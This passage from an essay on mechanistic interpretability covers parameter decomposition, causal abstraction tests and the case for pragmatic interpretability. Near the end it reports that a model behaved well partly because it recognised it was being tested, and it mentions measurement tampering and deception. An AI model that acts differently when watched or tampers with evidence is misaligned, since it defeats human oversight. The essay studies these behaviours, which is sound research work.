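In *Paper Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a forum discussion of SPD, a critic objected to the first demand. In superposition, the same weights are used in several computations, so the critic would expect the relevant parts to sum to more than the weights, as the four direction parts did. SPD would then treat the whole matrix as one mechanism and reveal nothing about the separate features that pass through it.

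An SPD author replied that this is the right answer when a network applies a single linear operation to everything. If the network goes on to do different things with different features, SPD should find separate parts. The critic objected that an MLP's second matrix feeds into the residual stream with no nonlinearity in between, so SPD might never split it up. The author expects that real networks often use this matrix as a single operation, since reading out each circuit's result separately would add a lot of noise.

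They disagree about what counts as a separate mechanism, and ablation alone can't settle that. The author also agreed that one of the toy models used to test SPD was a worse example of superposition than the researchers had hoped.

### An outside test on larger models

Shi and colleagues point out that parameter decomposition has been demonstrated only on models far smaller than those for which large collections of SAEs exist. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four texts that activated a part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. VPD scored 37% on GPT-2 small, but only 20% and 22% on the larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues had found that, in their own model, VPD did about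 as well as ordinary transcoders on this kind of test once they ignored very small importance values. Ignoring such values did not fix VPD's low scores on the larger models.

Cao and colleagues also removed the parts that seemed to affect a chosen SAE latent most. With VPD, this was no better targeted than removing random parts. They argue that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that researchers should use the network's activations to choose between them. Their own method, which does this, scored 57% to 68% on the odd-one-out test and allowed much more precise edits.

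These are poor results for VPD, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The editing test measures effects on an SAE trained at the matrix's own output. Cao and colleagues trained their method to reproduce that output, whereas VPD is mainly trained to preserve the model's final predictions. VPD also needs careful tuning for each new model, so the settings may partly explain the failure.

Their method also no longer requires the parts to survive every combination of ablations. It switches each part fully on or off and trains only with that one choice. The fake four-direction decomposition passes that same test. The method's parts score better on ease of description and editing, but those scores can't show that the network itself is divided the same way.

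## Is there one true mechanism for an explanation to match?

Every test of faithfulness compares an explanation with what the network does. At the lowest level, this is undisputed, because the network does arithmetic on its weights and activations and a researcher can print out every number. But a useful explanation has to be coarser than this, so the tests also assume that the arithmetic at least roughly follows some simpler procedure, that researchers agree on which states of the network may stand for which steps of that procedure, and that only one procedure fits under those rules.

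The first assumption has reasonable support. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between three researchers, one speaker says models could have been a complete mess, and cites induction heads and a neuron for French as signs that they have real structure, but also finds them very messy in many ways. Both points fit the causal scrubbing results on induction heads, where the standard explanation was informative but very incomplete. The other two assumptions face more serious challenges.

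### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes a XOR b.

An even smaller, invented network shows how two explanations can both pass. It has four neurons, with a and b equal to 0 or 1:

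p = ReLU(a − b)

q = ReLU(b − a)

r = ReLU(a + b)

s = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network answers "yes" if p + q + r − 2s is above 0.5. The total is 2 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so the answer is always right. If we delete either pair, p and q or r and s, the total is 1 or 0 instead of 2 or 0, and the answer is still always right. The circuit with p and q checks for "a without b, or b without a", and the circuit with r and s checks for "at least one, but not both".

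In this case we know that the network uses both circuits and that each explanation omits one. An interchange intervention would reveal this. If we run the network on (1, 0) but give p its value from (0, 0), the first explanation predicts "no", while the network still outputs "yes" because of r.

Interchange interventions didn't identify a single mechanism in the trained network. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found that the steps of both could be matched to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether. When they started from circuits instead, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

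No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. For example, a network that computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next can have two "incompatible" explanations that most people would see as parts of one account. But two different algorithms with perfect accuracy do conflict, and the tests could not resolve that conflict.

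It is less clear how much this matters for language models. The researchers acknowledge that their networks and tasks are very different from real ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were only three neurons wide. A language model has to fit many more tasks into its neurons, which might reduce the number of alternatives, but it also has many more neurons, which might increase it.

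### Any algorithm for almost any network

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Many methods are more flexible, such as DAS, which lets a step correspond to any direction in a layer. The definition of causal abstraction even lets a researcher apply any invertible function to the activations, swap part of the result between two inputs, and then apply the inverse.

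Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom, the test tells us almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task will match any network on every swap between real inputs, provided that:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
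- The algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose someone claims that a layer computes a yes-or-no variable V, which the network doesn't actually use. They can still make the claim pass a swap test with a codebook that re-describes the layer's state on each text as two entries, the value V should have and the number of the text. If V should be no for text 3 and yes for text 8, swapping V from text 8 into text 3 gives (yes, 3), which describes no real text. They can therefore translate (yes, 3) into any unused state, and they choose one that makes the later layers give the answer the claimed algorithm predicts.

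The theorem's conditions make this possible. The layer has a different state for each text, so the author can number the texts, and every answer has a state that leads to it, so the author can get whatever answer the algorithm requires. But if texts 3 and 8 had the same V, the swap would change nothing and the network's own answer would have to be right, so the theorem also requires the network to solve the task.

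In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible networks to find the re-description in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to choose the right name in a sentence, and the supposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The match was perfect even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

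Here the re-description, not the model, must be doing the task.

### Which mappings should count?

The most direct reply is to restrict the allowed re-descriptions, usually to linear ones such as rotations, because later layers can easily read information stored in that form. This ruled out most of the false matches. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the name task, the linear method's success rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most flexible method was nearly perfect from the start.

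Sutter and colleagues recommend linear methods when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. But they found no principled justification for restricting the search to linear methods, and the linear method sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned some of the task. A strict limit can also miss real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols as vectors. A vector's direction records the symbol, and its order of magnitude records the symbol's position. A linear search for the symbol at one position would do badly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model, which makes the linear assumption reasonable there but doesn't prove it.

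Restricting the mapping is a better answer to Sutter and colleagues than to Méloux and colleagues, who found many explanations without using rotations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* makes the related point that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every matching intervention, this does not show where the network represents each variable.

Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. The flexible method that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names it had not been trained on. An ordinary held-out sample would therefore have missed the problem, so the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the supposed variable.

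Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but object to the conclusion that it makes causal abstraction empty. Their example uses two circuits that each receive two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The other checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four shapes.

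The second circuit has no part that checks only the second pair, but we can recover that result by checking whether the circuit's two values agree. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", the second pair cannot match. We can also imitate any change to the first circuit by changing the second. To make the second circuit act as if the first pair matched, we set its first value to "yes" and replace the four-shape calculation with a check of the second pair alone.

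The second circuit therefore implements the first one's algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the mapping to control it. But doing so meant rewriting part of the circuit, not just changing a value. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can be present in this sense without being a good explanation. A good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do in new situations, which is more likely if its variables are ones the system itself uses.

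They also suggest that the mappings for a false algorithm are hard to learn, and point out that Sutter and colleagues failed to learn some of them. This is weak reassurance, because the failure concerned only one of the three algorithms tested on the shapes task, the one that begins by copying the first shape. For the other two, the flexible method came close to a perfect match at every layer.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

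Simplicity is a natural reason to choose among explanations that pass, but it is separate from faithfulness. For example, an explanation that uses many latents to approximate a helix might be accurate but complex. Olah compares this kind of complexity to a tax on understanding. He also expects faithfulness to be a matter of degree, and says that many criticisms of transcoders concern both complexity and unfaithfulness.

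Simplicity can still be evidence about the mechanism. Geiger and colleagues cite research suggesting that neural networks, like people, tend to learn in ways that favour compact solutions. One way to use this is to choose the explanation with the shortest total description:

total length = procedure + mapping to the network + list of exceptions

Counting the mapping toward an explanation's length works well against the codebook, which has a short procedure but an enormous mapping. With 1,000 texts and one yes-or-no variable V, the codebook needs 1,000 invented states, one for each text with the opposite value of V. A single direction in a layer of 16 neurons takes only 16 numbers.

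But the shortest description can also be wrong. In the four-neuron XOR network, "at least one, but not both" takes four logic gates if we allow only AND, OR and NOT, while "a without b, or b without a" takes five. By the tie-breaker, we would choose the first, although the network uses both. Olah's memorising latent is another example, since it made the transcoder sparser by describing something the layer doesn't do. We should therefore use simplicity only to rank explanations that have already passed demanding tests of faithfulness.

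Even then, the ranking may depend on arbitrary choices. If XOR counts as a basic operation, for example, a one-gate explanation ranks above both of the others. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation, and simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations. Researchers proposed solutions such as measuring a probe's description length, but none ended the debate.

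An explanation that perfectly matches a network's current behaviour is not always the most useful one. Suppose a network compares the two pairs of shapes correctly, except that it classifies one pair of different shapes as the same. The most accurate account includes this exception as part of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues point out that we might learn more from a simpler account, in which the network compares shapes but misrepresents one pair. The simpler account could better predict how the network will respond to further training, for instance if training corrects the mistake.

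### Do we need a single answer?

Some explanations differ only in their level of detail. For example, "the network checks whether its inputs differ" and "the network combines these four neurons" can both be true of the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level, so accepting several levels of description doesn't resolve the conflicts they found.

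They also consider whether we could accept conflicting explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. If an explanation lets us predict and control a network, perhaps it doesn't matter that a different explanation would work equally well.

This attitude is sensible when the explanations agree about everything we might do to the network, but risky when they have only agreed so far. Someone who claims that a network uses a particular algorithm could look for a rival explanation that passes the same tests, then find an input or intervention for which the two make different predictions. Even if several explanations pass, the tests have ruled out others, so failing to find a unique mechanism does not make every account of the network equally good.

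### Is faithfulness more than correct prediction?

One commenter wanted to test the hand-built XOR network and its cross-layer transcoder on new inputs, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions there. The researchers replied that there are several correct ways to multiply. On that view, faithfulness is a stronger claim than correct prediction, because a transcoder could produce the right outputs by a different method from the network's.

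One program might multiply by repeated addition and another by doubling. Like the two sorting programs, they return the same answers unless someone interferes with the computation partway through.

The difference between the two procedures matters if we want to change the program, because the same change can affect them differently. It also matters for further training. Geiger and colleagues note that we often want to predict how a system will adapt to new tasks, which depends on how it learns and not just on what it does now.

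The two sides disagree less if "new conditions" includes edits and further training as well as new inputs. An explanation that predicted the network's behavior under all three would be faithful for nearly every practical purpose. If two explanations both did this and still differed, it is hard to see what evidence could decide between them.

Prediction on new inputs is by itself a weaker but useful standard. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, treats it as necessary for an explanation to be faithful and complete. It tests whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour in written scenarios, with some details held back for the test. An explanation that fails has a serious gap, but passing does not show that it describes the right procedure.

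### Judging methods by what they are good for

In a later review of causal scrubbing under Redwood Research's original post, Buck Shlegeris said he thought faithful explanations were infeasible for anything beyond toy models, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He recommended judging methods that use a model's internals by their performance on other tasks, such as detecting measurement tampering, where a model interferes with the evidence people use to judge its work.

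He had earlier compared this approach with language model training. Developers train a model to predict web text, but they want it to understand language, so they judge it largely by the text it writes. In the same way, a faithfulness score could guide the search for explanations without being the final measure of their quality.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from aiming for complete reverse engineering to working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", which have a clear result and stand in for a larger goal.

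Its experience with SAEs was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their loss recovered at a given sparsity, but could not tell how a smaller error affected their usefulness. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team expected classifiers built from a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

They also cite a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

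The example shows that researchers can learn something important about a model without fully explaining it, but they still face questions of faithfulness. The 8% figure indicates how the model would behave outside a test only if subtracting the direction mainly reduced the model's awareness of being tested, without also making bad behaviour more likely in some other way. This condition is a claim about what the direction does inside the model, though a much smaller one than a complete explanation.

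The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the change because interpretability methods must now compete with methods that ignore a model's internals and often need fewer resources. Researchers may then keep the methods that score best rather than those that produce understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that major scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone knows how they will be useful. The DeepMind team does not argue that ambitious reverse engineering should stop.

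Olah continues because people could trust a transcoder that captures the true mechanisms, even untidily, and use it to learn true things about a model. It would also help them predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, as Olah hopes, and edit its weights, as Bushnaq and colleagues hope.

So far, the evidence is stronger for the point about prediction, since some otherwise accurate transcoders did badly on slightly different activations. The evidence on editing is mixed, because ordinary training, once it had enough examples, beat Bushnaq and colleagues' hand edit.

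Practical tasks also have a limit. To score a method on detecting deception, for example, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model is deceptive. They can create such cases, but a future model might deceive people by a different mechanism. A good score on the known cases doesn't show whether the method would still work, because that depends partly on what the method detects.
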